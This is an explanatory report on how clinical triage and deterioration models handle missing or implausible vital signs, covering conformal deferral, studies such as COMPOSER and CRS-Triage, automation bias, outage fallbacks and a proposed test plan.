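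The guarantee also does not apply specifically to the patients for whom the system gives an answer. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, built a conformal model from 560,486 adult emergency visits to predict at triage where patients would go next. Suppose a model of this kind, with a 90% target, answered "I don't know" for a third of patients, and each "I don't know" stood for a set containing every possible answer. None of those sets could be wrong, so a 10% overall error rate would fall entirely on the other two-thirds of patients, and 15% of the definite answers would be wrong.

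Patients whom a system defers are not a random sample. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* sets a limit on errors among the patients the system answers for, and calibrates the prediction sets for deferred patients using only past cases that the same rule would have deferred.

Missing data create a similar problem, because a cut-off calculated from all patients may be wrong for those who lack a particular measurement. You et al. divide patients by whether one chosen measurement is on record and give each group its own cut-off. They tested this on predictions of death in 82 American hospitals and measured how far the worse of the two groups was from the 90% target. The average error fell from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points for logistic regression, but only from 2.9 to 2.6 for XGBoost. Dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk worked better, with errors of 1.4 points for logistic regression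 and 0.9 for XGBoost.

Even these figures combine patients from different hospitals, which can hide failures at individual hospitals. If the sets include the true answer for 84% of patients at one hospital and 96% at another of the same size, the combined figure is 90%. When You and colleagues measured each hospital separately, the benefit of grouping by missingness shrank for all three models, and grouping made XGBoost's results worse.

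### Why the guarantee weakens in a new hospital

Once the patients or the records change, the new scores may no longer rank evenly among the old ones. If 25% of patients at a new hospital score above the old cut-off, the sets will include the right answer for only 75% of patients there, and nothing in the output will show this.

Sometimes only the records change. In the earlier oxygen sensor example, patients with a blank reading had a 1% risk before the sensor failed and a 10% risk afterwards. With the cut-off at 0.85, the model gives all of these patients the set "low". That set is right for 99% of them before the failure but only 90% afterwards. The system keeps answering because it still estimates their risk at 1%.

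In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, Tuwani and Beam (2023) measured the effect by moving models between American hospitals. For predictions of death in intensive care, the standard method fell short of its 90% target in 63% of tests, by up to about 30 percentage points. But the 63% figure seems to include shortfalls as small as one point, which would often occur by chance even between two identical hospitals.

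Their remedy is to train a separate model to distinguish the two hospitals' records, then give more weight to calibration patients who resemble those at the new hospital when the software sets the cut-off. This requires records from the new hospital but no outcomes. It reduced the failures from 63% to 5% but made the answers less specific. The average set grew from 1.31 answers to 1.64, out of a possible two. If no sets were empty, the share of patients with both answers in their set rose from 31% to 64%, so a system that deferred all of them would answer for only 36% of patients.

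Weighting can correct for a different mix of records, such as more elderly patients, but not for a sensor failure that changes the risk associated with a missing value. Only patient outcomes from after the failure would reveal that change.

A system may defer more often when its data changes and still be less accurate on the cases it answers. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a model for sorting images of skin lesions answered 32.4% of cases from its original source and 11.5% from an outside source. Its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 97.9% to 93.0%.

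Kwon and Kim (2026) combine conformal prediction with explicit costs in a system for triage tasks such as early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They choose the deferral threshold that gives the lowest total cost on a set of past patients. Unlike a threshold calculated from p, this one is based on what happened to those patients, so it allows for some errors in the model's probabilities. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, when the system answered 80% of cases, errors among those cases fell by 49.6%. On data from a later period, expected costs rose by 25.1%. The share of prediction sets that contained the true answer fell by 2.7 percentage points with the standard method and 1.8 with weighting.

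Those figures come second-hand from a company that sells AI services and need checking against the original. The summary calls the 25.1% increase acceptable for a system under monitoring, but the threshold that was cheapest for last year's patients may not be cheapest for this year's.

### COMPOSER

COMPOSER, a model designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it, uses conformal prediction to check whether a patient's record is familiar enough for it to make a prediction. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe the model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. They used records of 515,720 patients from the emergency departments and intensive care units of two American health systems.

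The model makes a new prediction every hour. It first reduces the influence of old readings by multiplying each standardised value by

f = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × t / 24)))

where t is the number of hours since staff took the reading and α is a number learned separately for each input. A new reading has a weight of 1. If α is 1, a 12-hour-old reading has a weight of 0.76 and a day-old one 0.54. As standardised values have an average of zero, this moves old readings towards the average, which is also what the software enters for a measurement that nobody has taken yet.

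A neural network then compresses the record into fewer numbers, and the conformal test compares these with two stored collections of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each collection, the software calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new record. If either share is above 5%, the record passes and the model estimates the patient's risk of sepsis. Suppose each collection holds 1,000 examples, and 30 in one and 20 in the other are at least as unusual as the new record. The shares are 3% and 2%, so the model labels the record "indeterminate" and gives no score.

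The choice of stored examples controls how strict the test is. Shashikumar and colleagues tried different limits on how many values an example could lack and how badly the model could misjudge it. They kept the limits that performed best on a measure that favors detecting sepsis over avoiding false alarms. The collections therefore contain few very sparse examples, so a record like that can fail the test.

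Across more than 6 million hourly windows, the model labelled roughly 20% of those without sepsis and 8% of those with sepsis as indeterminate. In the emergency departments, the figures were 13.6–16.1% and 6.5–9.9%, respectively. Typically, about 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant window rejected and so received no score.

Because of this difference, an indeterminate label is itself evidence about whether sepsis is present. Suppose 400 of 10,000 windows involve sepsis. The test would label 32 of these and 1,920 of the others indeterminate, so sepsis would be present in 1.6% of indeterminate windows, compared with 4% overall. The lower rate comes from the particular patients and stored examples in this study. A new kind of very sick patient could get the same label, so the low rate could falsely reassure staff.

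It is unclear how much the test itself reduces false alarms. In the second health system's emergency departments, COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than an ordinary neural network. But the ordinary network also lacked the weighting of old readings, so the difference may not be due to withholding scores alone. The share of alarms that were correct was also nearly the same, at 13.4% for COMPOSER and 13.0% for the ordinary network. If both sets of figures count the same alarms, correct alarms must have fallen by nearly the same percentage as false ones, although many of the lost correct alarms could have been repeats for the same patients.

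The study also provides little evidence about the first minutes after arrival. In the emergency departments, predictions began in the second hour, and the researchers excluded patients with no heart rate or blood pressure on record by then. Those are among the patients for whom a triage system would most need to withhold unreliable scores.

### CRS-Triage

Qiang and colleagues designed CRS-Triage for use during triage. One part of the model predicts the acuity level from vital signs and other structured data, and another predicts it from the chief complaint. The system combines the two predictions and calculates a confidence score, which determines whether it answers or defers.

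One ingredient of that score is the reliability of the structured data:

reliability = (sum of the weights of the recorded inputs) / (sum of the weights of all inputs)

The model learns one weight for each input and uses the same weights for every patient. For example, if the weights were 3 each for respiratory rate and saturation, 2 each for pulse and blood pressure, and 1 each for temperature and age, they would add up to 12. The man with the fever is missing respiratory rate and saturation, so his remaining inputs have a total weight of 6 and his reliability is 6/12, or 0.5.

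This formula measures only whether values are present. If a nurse mistypes the man's respiratory rate as 260 and his saturation as 9.2%, his reliability value rises from 0.5 to 1. A range check could prevent this by blanking both entries before the calculation, but it would not catch a plausible error, such as a temperature of 36.0 °C that nobody measured.

The formula also does not account for whether the missing readings affect the decision. A patient missing the same two readings still gets 0.5 even if the other readings already justify an emergency response. The same-decision probability would differ between the two patients.

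The full confidence score is less limited because it also includes the reliability of the text, the certainty of each prediction, how closely the two predictions agree, and how much more likely the top acuity level is than the next. A false pulse of 18 in a patient with a twisted ankle might make the two predictions disagree, which would lower the confidence. Qiang and colleagues tested for such conflicts by swapping chief complaints between patients with different acuity levels, and detected them with an AUROC of 0.823 on MIMIC. They did not report a similar test with wrong vital signs.

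To test the effect of missing data, they hid half of the recorded structured inputs at random, and average reliability fell to 0.684 on MIMIC. The reliability score counts recorded values, so it has to fall when some are removed. By the formula it should fall by half, and the smaller drop may come from how they normalised the figures. The paper gives no triage error rates for these incomplete records, so it doesn't show whether under-triage rose or whether the system deferred the patients it would have triaged wrongly.

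Deferral improved the accepted answers on ordinary records. The system under-triaged 9.6% of MIMIC patients when it answered for all of them. When it answered only for the 80% with the highest confidence, it under-triaged 4.7% of those. Choosing the 80% by lowest expected penalty instead gave 5.1%. On a second dataset, MC-MED, under-triage fell from 11.2% to 5.3%.

Confidence scores are not always a reliable guide to which predictions to withhold. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* tested models that classify clinical conditions and found that withholding uncertain predictions could make performance substantially worse. The models often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, especially for rarer conditions.

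The results for CRS-Triage are also much better than others from similar data. Its quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the recorded acuity level, was 0.846 on MIMIC. Yang and Mitr's model, which also used vital signs and the chief complaint, reached 0.636 in adults, most of them from the same database. CRS-Triage also used information about how patients arrived, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the figures need independent confirmation.

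Qiang and colleagues also varied the penalty for under-triage, with these results on MIMIC when the system answered for everyone:

| Penalty for under-triage relative to over-triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

The trade-off between over-triage and under-triage worsens as the penalty rises. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 adds about 0.7 over-triaged patients for each under-triaged patient avoided, and raising it from 3 to 5 adds about 2.1. The researchers chose 3, the ratio in the two-level example, as a practical compromise.

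Deferral reduces under-triage among the accepted cases partly by passing the difficult patients to staff. The model would under-triage 9.6 of every 100 MIMIC patients if it answered for all of them. It under-triages 3.8 among the 80 it accepts. The other 5.8 are among the 20 it defers, which is about 29% of that group. Deferral would reduce under-triage overall only if staff under-triaged a smaller share of those 20 patients. The study cannot show whether they would, because it treats the acuity level that staff recorded as the correct answer.

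## What should happen when there is no reliable score?

When the system withholds a patient's score, the patient still needs a place in the queue. If staff see an empty box and move on, the patient waits like someone with a low score. The software therefore needs a planned response for these cases, which takes staff time. In a department with 200 arrivals a day, withholding scores for 20% of them means 40 extra reviews a day.

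### What hospital systems do now

Some hospital software withholds the total score when a reading is missing but leaves the other readings visible. NHS Lothian's *NEWS2 and Deteriorating Patient Overview Board* (2026), a staff guide from the health board for the Edinburgh area, describes a form with six required vital signs. If a nurse leaves one blank, the software asks for confirmation and displays "INC", for incomplete, instead of the NEWS2 total, but it still shows the points for each recorded reading.

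If a nurse tries to measure oxygen saturation or systolic blood pressure and can't get a reading, they can tick "unrecordable" on the form instead of leaving the field blank. This brings up a reminder to escalate the patient's care immediately and turns the cell red on the graph. Ticking "Observations not taken" greys out the whole column, and the nurse has to give a reason.

The software works out the recommended response from the total score, which is a weakness when a reading is missing. If a patient already has 7 points and lacks only a temperature, the display still reads "INC". The recommendation presumably doesn't appear either, so someone has to notice the points for the other readings. A display of "at least 7" would be safer.

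Other hospitals try to prevent missing measurements. University Hospitals Sussex's *Record an Observation Set* (2023) lists the vital signs as mandatory entries, along with the patient's oxygen supply and pain on movement. Mandatory fields stop nurses from overlooking a measurement, but they may also encourage nurses to guess. Staff already seem to invent some readings, such as the Oxford temperatures of exactly 36.0 °C.

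*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that showed clinicians the words "Missing Data" instead of a score if a value was missing. It ran in the live records of a New York hospital group and predicted which patients would avoid serious problems for the next 96 hours, so that doctors could consider sending them home. Patients still got a score if an item didn't apply to them. For example, a patient on a stronger oxygen device had "N/A" for the flow through a nasal tube.

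Blocking the score suits a tool that identifies low-risk patients, because a patient without a score stays in hospital, which uses a bed but is fairly safe. At triage, a patient without a score stays in the waiting room, so blocking the score could be dangerous unless the display also includes instructions for the nurse.

The COVID-19 team handled missing data differently when it tested the model on past records. It dropped the 4% of prediction times with no vital signs, carried earlier readings forward and entered zeros for laboratory results that were still missing. The accuracy figures from that test may therefore include patients for whom the live system would have given no score.

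Some systems always produce a score, even when data are missing. Sim and colleagues' *Validation of a deep-learning-based early-warning system* lists an oxygen saturation of 100% and a coma score of 15, both the best possible readings, as the values for filling gaps.

It is harder to find out how commercial triage tools behave. Beckman Coulter's product page for TriageGO, the tool in the Johns Hopkins study, lists vital signs among the inputs and marks only medical history "if available". That may mean the tool requires vital signs, but it doesn't show what a nurse sees when one is missing.

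### How staff respond to a doubtful or missing score

It is risky to display a doubtful score with a warning and rely on staff to ignore it when necessary. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

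Nurses may also accept advice that they do not fully trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants rated incorrect recommendations as less trustworthy but still accepted half of them. A label such as "low confidence" might therefore lower a nurse's trust in a score without changing the decision. But the effect varies between settings, and the same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice overall.

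Hiding the doubtful prediction avoids this problem but can create another. The study of 259 clinicians in the previous section also examined treatment. Participants read case summaries of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The model made a separate prediction for each condition. For one group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, report these results for the predictions that the software withheld or would have withheld:

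| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Deferral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The deferral message prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. That is a poor trade-off for triage, where a missed treatment corresponds to under-triage.

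Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, or paid more attention to the conditions with visible predictions. Participants had to confirm before starting that they understood a deferral was not a prediction either way, so explaining this once may not be enough. The American triage tool that makes separate estimates for critical care, emergency surgery and admission could have the same problem if it withheld only one of them.

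Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one, but by only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians. The main results also have wide confidence intervals, and the order of the cases could have affected these results because the cases without AI always came first.

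How a system tells people that it is deferring also matters. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested different messages on people making judgements from conservation data. Participants did significantly better when they knew that the system was deferring but could not see its prediction. If the same is true at triage, the software should say that it is deferring and hide the score.

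A triage message could also state the reason and the next step, for example "No score: respiratory rate missing. Count breaths now. Urgent illness not ruled out." This wording is meant to prevent the misreading that Jabbour and colleagues suspected, but none of these experiments tested such wording or warnings about unusual inputs. A hospital would need to try its messages on triage nurses and count the under-triaged patients, because overall accuracy could hide a change in under-triage.

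### Comparing the defaults

The table compares five defaults for the 40 deferred patients. It assumes 5 minutes for a second clinician's review and 15 minutes for an urgent assessment. The measurement time comes from NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, a summary of research on a tablet-based system for recording vital signs. Staff needed 150 seconds on average to take a full set of observations and get a score. The other entries are based on reasoning.

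| Default | Who is protected | Who may wait too long | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show no score | Patients who would have had a falsely low score | Patients whose recorded readings already justify an alert | 200 minutes of reviews |
| Show a partial score marked incomplete | Patients with enough recorded points for an alert | Patients with a low partial score, if staff overlook the label | Little, unless staff look for the missing readings |
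| Assume the worst | Very sick patients with missing readings | Other urgent patients in the same queue | 600 minutes of urgent assessments |
| Keep the nurse's level | Patients whose illness the nurse has recognised | Patients whom the nurse has under-triaged | None beyond ordinary triage |
| Ask for the missing measurement | Patients whose missing reading is abnormal | People waiting behind them for triage | Up to 100 minutes of measuring |

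These defaults can be combined. The software can keep the nurse's level, show any alert that the recorded readings already justify, and ask for the missing measurement. This would take up to 100 minutes a day, and less if most patients lack only one reading. The software would also hide a low partial score, because users might mistake it for a complete one, as in the maternity incidents that MNSI investigated.

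Keeping the nurse's level works as a safeguard only if the nurse chose it independently, so it seems sensible for nurses to enter a level before the software displays anything. A wrong score or a badly worded deferral could then influence only later changes to that level, and the hospital could review those changes.

### Should missing data ever lower a patient's urgency?

A simple safety rule is that missing data should never lower a patient's urgency. Its effect depends on what "lower" is compared with.

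The rule does very little if the comparison is with the recorded readings alone. Normal-value imputation already satisfies it in NEWS2, because a blank never subtracts points, yet the feverish man scores 3 instead of 8.

If the rule compares the result with the level that a full set of readings would have given, only assuming the worst possible value for each missing reading is certain to satisfy it. The feverish man would then score 9, but a healthy young adult with a twisted ankle and no recorded readings would score 20, the maximum.

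The objection to treating every missing blood pressure as dangerously low is that it would crowd the urgent queue. In Albacete, about 125 of the 225 patients who arrived each day had no recorded blood pressure, so more than half of all arrivals would be sent for urgent review. Hardly any of the patients without a reading were at level I, and staff had already recognised those few as critically ill.

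Crowding harms the patients whom the rule is meant to protect. Suppose one doctor assesses urgent patients in order of arrival, taking 15 minutes each on average. If patients arrive at random and assessment times vary in a standard way (an exponential distribution), the average wait is

wait = 15 minutes × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the day that the doctor spends on assessments. With 20 urgent patients a day, u is 300/1,440, or 0.21, and the average wait is about 4 minutes. Adding the 40 deferred patients raises u to 0.63 and the wait to 25 minutes. A real department has more doctors and can reorder its queue, but the wait still rises steeply as staff run out of spare time.

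A more practical version compares the model's level with the nurse's. While the record is incomplete, the model may move a patient up but not down:

final level = the more urgent of the nurse's level and the level that the recorded readings justify

If the nurse chose level 3, the patient moves to level 2 when the readings justify it, but stays at level 3 when they suggest level 4. This rule keeps some over-triage that a correct prediction would have removed. It also doesn't help an under-triaged patient whose only abnormal reading is missing, so the software still has to prompt for that measurement.

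### Responses to five situations

| Situation | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One vital sign is absent | Keep the nurse's level, show any alert already justified, and ask for the reading. If staff tried and failed to get one, escalate immediately. | Partly evidence: MNSI linked scores from incomplete observations to delayed care. NHS Lothian already escalates failed readings. The combination is reasoning. |
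| A value is implausible | Keep the original entry but leave it out of the score. Ask for a second measurement, preferably by another method. | Reasoning |
| Staff confirm an extreme value | Accept the value and alert a clinician at once, whatever the model predicts. | Partly evidence: studies have measured the extra workload from single-reading alerts. Bypassing the model is reasoning. |
| The patient is unlike the training data | Withhold the model's level, name the unusual feature, and use the ordinary triage protocol. | Partly evidence: the adult-trained model performed much worse in children. The benefit of a warning is reasoning. |
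| The data feed is down for everyone | Switch off the model for the whole department and triage by hand. | Existing hospital practice, with evidence that manual scoring causes errors |

The first three situations can follow one another for the same patient. Suppose a nurse enters a temperature of 29.1 °C. The software prompts for another reading, and until it is entered the patient has no valid temperature. If the second reading is also 29.1 °C, the software should accept it even though it is outside the usual limits, because another prompt would only delay the treatment of a real emergency.

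An unfamiliar patient needs a different response, because another measurement usually won't help. The nurse needs to know that the model does not apply, and needs a protocol that covers this patient.

### Danger signs and time limits

Some findings should trigger a response whatever the model predicts. The Boston hospital's level 1 criteria, such as having no pulse, already work this way. A rule like this doesn't need a complete record and still works when the model is switched off.

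Separate rules also protect patients from mistakes in the model. The COVID-19 model used a straight-line relationship for each input, so a dangerously low temperature counted as a slightly good sign, which Razavian and colleagues describe as clinically concerning. A separate alert for low temperatures would catch these patients without changing the model.

However, the list of danger signs has to be short. The Royal College of Physicians reports an analysis of what would happen if any single 3-point reading triggered the same response as a NEWS2 total of 5. Workload would rise by 40%, but staff would detect only 3% more adverse outcomes. NEWS2 therefore gives a single 3-point reading a lower alert level than a total of 5.

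Staff concern can be a danger sign too. Under the NHS Lothian guide, staff should always escalate if they are worried, whatever the total score. The paper chart in the Oxford surgical study had an option for recording concern, but it added no points. Clifton and colleagues suggest including it in the score, because staff seemed to notice some changes before they appeared in the vital signs. They also warn that a normal score could lead staff to dismiss their own concerns.

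Patients without a danger sign can still get worse while they wait, so every deferral needs a deadline. One way to set it is by the most urgent response the patient could need once the missing readings are known. The feverish man might need an emergency response, so staff should get his readings within the 30 minutes allowed for that response on the wards. At triage the limit should probably be shorter, since the measurements take only a few minutes. Staff would then use the worst case to decide how soon to measure him, without moving him ahead of patients with known emergencies.

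Someone also has to notice when the deadline passes. The Lothian software shows a bell when ward observations are due within 10 minutes and another when they are overdue. It shows no bells for patients who need observations every 15 or 30 minutes, and its overview board for deteriorating patients leaves out the emergency department. A triage system would need to cover both these frequent observations and the emergency department.

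Lothian's escalation record is a better example for triage. Its icon changes when staff begin to respond and disappears when they finish. If nobody responds, staff can escalate again. A deferral could work the same way, going first to the triage nurse and then to a senior clinician if the reading is still missing at the deadline.

### When the data feed fails

A failed data feed can remove one vital sign from every new record. Deferring patients one at a time would produce 200 messages a day about a single fault. The software should instead detect the outage and send one alert to the whole department.

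When several patients in a row are missing the same reading, the data feed may have failed. In MIMIC, 4.0% of triage entries have no heart rate. If gaps occurred independently, the chance that five patients in a row lacked one would be 0.04⁵, or about 1 in 10 million. But gaps are not always independent, since several badly injured people from the same crash could arrive without readings. Staff should therefore check the feed before they switch off the model.

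During an outage, NHS Lothian staff record observations on paper NEWS charts and look up earlier readings in a separate contingency app. A triage department can do much the same, because nurses can assign acuity levels from the usual protocol without a model. The nurses need printed charts, a way to see the whole queue, and a named person to decide when the software is safe to use again.

Manual scoring can serve as a fallback, but staff make errors too. In the Oxford study, Clifton and colleagues found a scoring mistake in 16.9% of the observation sets that had every reading and all the points filled in. Mistakes were most common when a patient first became unstable. Staff mis-scored 55.3% of the sets that came right after a run of zero totals, compared with 3.0% of the sets during the run.

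Those nurses used the paper chart every day. Staff who normally rely on software might make more mistakes, so departments should practise manual triage before they need it. A second person could also check the totals during an outage.

Once the feed works again, staff can copy the paper readings into the record. The Lothian form lets them enter the time of each measurement, so an old reading doesn't look like a new one. The hospital should also label the outage in its data. Otherwise, a model later trained on those records could treat blanks caused by the broken feed as if nurses had decided not to measure.

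## How is behaviour on incomplete records tested, and what do the rules require?

Developers can test the effect of a missing vital sign on a triage model in two ways. They can retrain the model without it, which measures how much information the vital sign adds to the other inputs. Or they can hide it from a finished model, which shows how the hospital's software will behave when a nurse leaves the field blank. The results can differ widely because only retraining lets the model give more weight to the remaining inputs.

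Suppose a model adds up two warning signs, fast breathing (b) and low oxygen saturation (s), each measured in standard deviations from the average:

log-odds = −3 + b + s

A patient who is two standard deviations worse than average on both of the model's inputs has a predicted risk of 73%. If his breathing rate is missing and the software fills in the average, the predicted risk falls to 27%.

Now suppose the developer retrains the model without the breathing rate. If the two signs have a correlation of 0.8, saturation provides much of the missing information, and its weight rises to about 1.8. The retrained model gives the same patient a risk of about 65%. A developer who reported only this result would conclude that a missing breathing rate hardly matters, but the model in the hospital, which has not been retrained, would miss the patient.

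Qiang and colleagues hid half of CRS-Triage's inputs, and the Korean team tried different ways of filling in missing values in VC-MAES. Both tested a finished model without retraining it. Retraining is useful for a different decision, such as which sensors to buy for an ambulance.

### Retraining without each vital sign

*Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* retrained its models for every set of inputs to test how well a model could work after a mass-casualty incident (MCI), when staff might have only a few measurements. The models predicted death in hospital from the first hour's data for 10,000 adult patients in MIMIC. These patients were much sicker than ordinary arrivals: 12.1% died, and 45.1% went to intensive care within a day.

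The table shows the results for XGBoost. The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which depends more heavily on how many of the patients ranked as high-risk actually died. A random ranking would score about 0.12.

| Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including laboratory results | 0.809 | 0.382 |
| Vital signs, with consciousness and oxygen support | 0.750 | 0.296 |
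| Heart rate removed | 0.599 | 0.192 |
| Oxygen saturation removed | 0.598 | 0.191 |
| Temperature removed | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| Systolic blood pressure removed | 0.588 | 0.190 |
| Respiratory rate removed | 0.586 | 0.183 |
| Respiratory rate only | 0.602 | 0.173 |
| Heart rate only | 0.542 | 0.154 |

The researchers conclude that respiratory and oxygen measures matter most, and that performance declines gradually as inputs are removed. The table supports neither claim well. Removing any one vital sign lowers the AUROC by about 0.15, yet a model with only the respiratory rate does slightly better than models with four vital signs. The most likely explanation is that the reduced sets also left out consciousness and oxygen support, so most of the drop would come from losing those two.

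The five vital signs are also hard to rank, because their AUROCs lie within 0.013 of each other and each has a standard deviation of between 0.012 and 0.019. By AUPRC, temperature is the most important, and oxygen saturation is about as important as heart rate.

In a second test, on predicting transfer to intensive care, removing one vital sign lowered the AUPRC by only 0.018 to 0.040. The drop was largest for blood pressure and smallest for oxygen saturation.

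The evidence for oxygen measures comes more from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. Supplemental oxygen, saturation and respiratory rate were among the strongest contributors. But whether a patient is on oxygen depends on a staff decision as well as the patient's condition, so a model used in the field might not have that information.

### Hiding variables from a finished model

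In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) removed whole variables from patients' records after training the model. TRIAGE is a language model that estimates risk from repeated measurements over hours or days, and despite its name, it is not a tool for the emergency department front desk. It estimates the risk of death in hospital on four of its five datasets and of sepsis within six hours on the fifth.

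Jang and colleagues designed their model to write out the evidence for each possible outcome before giving a probability, because ordinary step-by-step reasoning made language models far too confident. When one model reasoned before answering, its lowest confidence for any of 3,228 patients was 0.9998, so the scores were almost useless for ranking patients.

In the robustness test, the researchers removed 10% to 50% of the variables at random. They averaged the AUROC and AUPRC across the five datasets and compared TRIAGE with four other models:

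| Model | Fall between 10% and 50% removed (points out of 100) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| TRIAGE | 6.6 | 10.4% |
| GRU-D | 6.9 | 11.3% |
| STraTS | 6.9 | 11.6% |
| TimeCAP | 8.6 | 15.8% |
| KEDGN | 10.5 | 17.8% |

TRIAGE lost the least performance, but its lead over GRU-D, a much older method, is only 0.3 points. The figures also start at 10% removed, so they don't show how much performance drops when the first few variables are lost. The test measured how well the models ranked patients but not whether their probabilities stayed accurate, which a triage system with fixed thresholds also needs.

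Random removal is also a mild test, as another experiment in the same paper shows. For 1,000 patients, Jang and colleagues compared erasing the measurements that the model had cited as evidence for its prediction with erasing the same number at random. Random erasure hardly changed the predictions, but when they erased all the cited evidence, agreement with the original predictions fell below chance. A hospital that tested only random gaps could therefore miss a model's serious dependence on a few readings.

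The researchers also checked the written explanations in 1,000 cases and found that 1.3% cited a measurement or value absent from the record. That rate is low, but a busy nurse would struggle to spot an invented normal blood pressure.

### Do language models use vital signs at triage?

A model can pass a test that hides vital signs because it never made much use of them. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) gave language models 2,000 MIMIC cases with and without the first vital signs. They measured how often the model matched the recorded triage level, and how often it either matched or was one level too urgent.

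| Model | Exact match without vital signs | Exact match with them | Looser measure without them | Looser measure with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search of medical abstracts | 64.10% | 65.75% | 78.20% | 77.15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.20% | 64.40% | 82.80% | 82.40% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 58.35% | 61.65% | 74.40% | 74.55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57.70% | 59.00% | 71.80% | 66.15% |

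Including vital signs raised exact matches by only 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. For Claude 3 Haiku, it also lowered the looser measure by 5.65 points, so serious errors (ratings that were too low or at least two levels too high) became more common. These models are now old, and the symptom descriptions came from hospital notes that may already have indicated how ill the patient was.

Newer models have shown a similar weakness in conversations. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The models read conversations between a nurse and a patient in stages and gave a triage level at each stage. The first four turns covered the chief complaint; the vital signs and history came later. Language models generated 425 of the conversations, and clinicians wrote the other 50.

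The models did not improve significantly between the first stage and the last, despite having more information. Deleting parts of the later conversation also made almost no difference, while deleting the opening turns changed agreement with the correct level by 0.02 to 0.21 in quadratic weighted kappa. Judged only by lost accuracy, these models would appear very robust to missing vital signs.

The models detected the later information. When asked to list warning signs from the turns after the chief complaint, two of them jointly found an average of 3.8 in the simulated level 1 conversations and 1.8 in the level 5 ones. But in the four models whose probabilities were available, the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of between two and six as the conversation went on.

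The format seems to matter too. The six models reached a kappa of 0.592 to 0.701 when given the same simulated cases as complete written records.

In a further test, the models could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level. Most chose after a quarter or half of the remaining turns. Three clinicians given 50 of the same conversations tended to wait longer, and their kappas were 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, compared with 0.295 for the best model. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would prompt a nurse to measure a missing blood pressure, because the next part of the conversation arrived whether or not the model had detected the gap.

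Some results look better because of which patients were included. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* reports that language models judged severity accurately from real emergency department conversations without vital signs. The study included only patients at levels 3 to 5 of the Korean triage scale, leaving out the two most urgent levels, where a missed abnormal reading could do the most harm.

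Other researchers claim that language models cope with incomplete records better than older methods. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, selected 1,000 MIMIC test patients, ensuring that some had missing values. With their best method, GPT-4o received 40 similar past cases before each decision and reached a kappa of 0.654, compared with 0.216 for XGBoost.

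This is weak evidence about missing data. The language model could use the chief complaint, but XGBoost and logistic regression could not, and the paper gives no separate results for incomplete records. The gap also shrank in the 2026 journal version, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, where XGBoost's kappa rose to 0.408. In that version, a small neural network that could use the complaint matched the language model's accuracy (67.9% and 67.8%), although the network's kappa was lower, at 0.572.

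### A test plan for a triage model

A sound test would use both altered records, whose original values the tester knows, and real incomplete ones. Testing would then continue once the model is in live use.

| Test | Method | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden readings | Remove values from complete records, following real patterns of gaps | Patients whose level becomes less urgent |
| Real incomplete records | Run the model on past records that already have gaps | Under-triage, separately for each common pattern |
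| Wrong numbers | Change units, swap fields or drop digits | Changed levels with no warning |
| Dangerous readings | Replace a normal value with a critical one | Patients whose level does not become more urgent |
| Silent trial | Run the model on live data without showing staff the result | Differences between live inputs and the finished record |
| Monitoring | Track gaps and rejected values after launch | Sudden changes, by vital sign and triage level |

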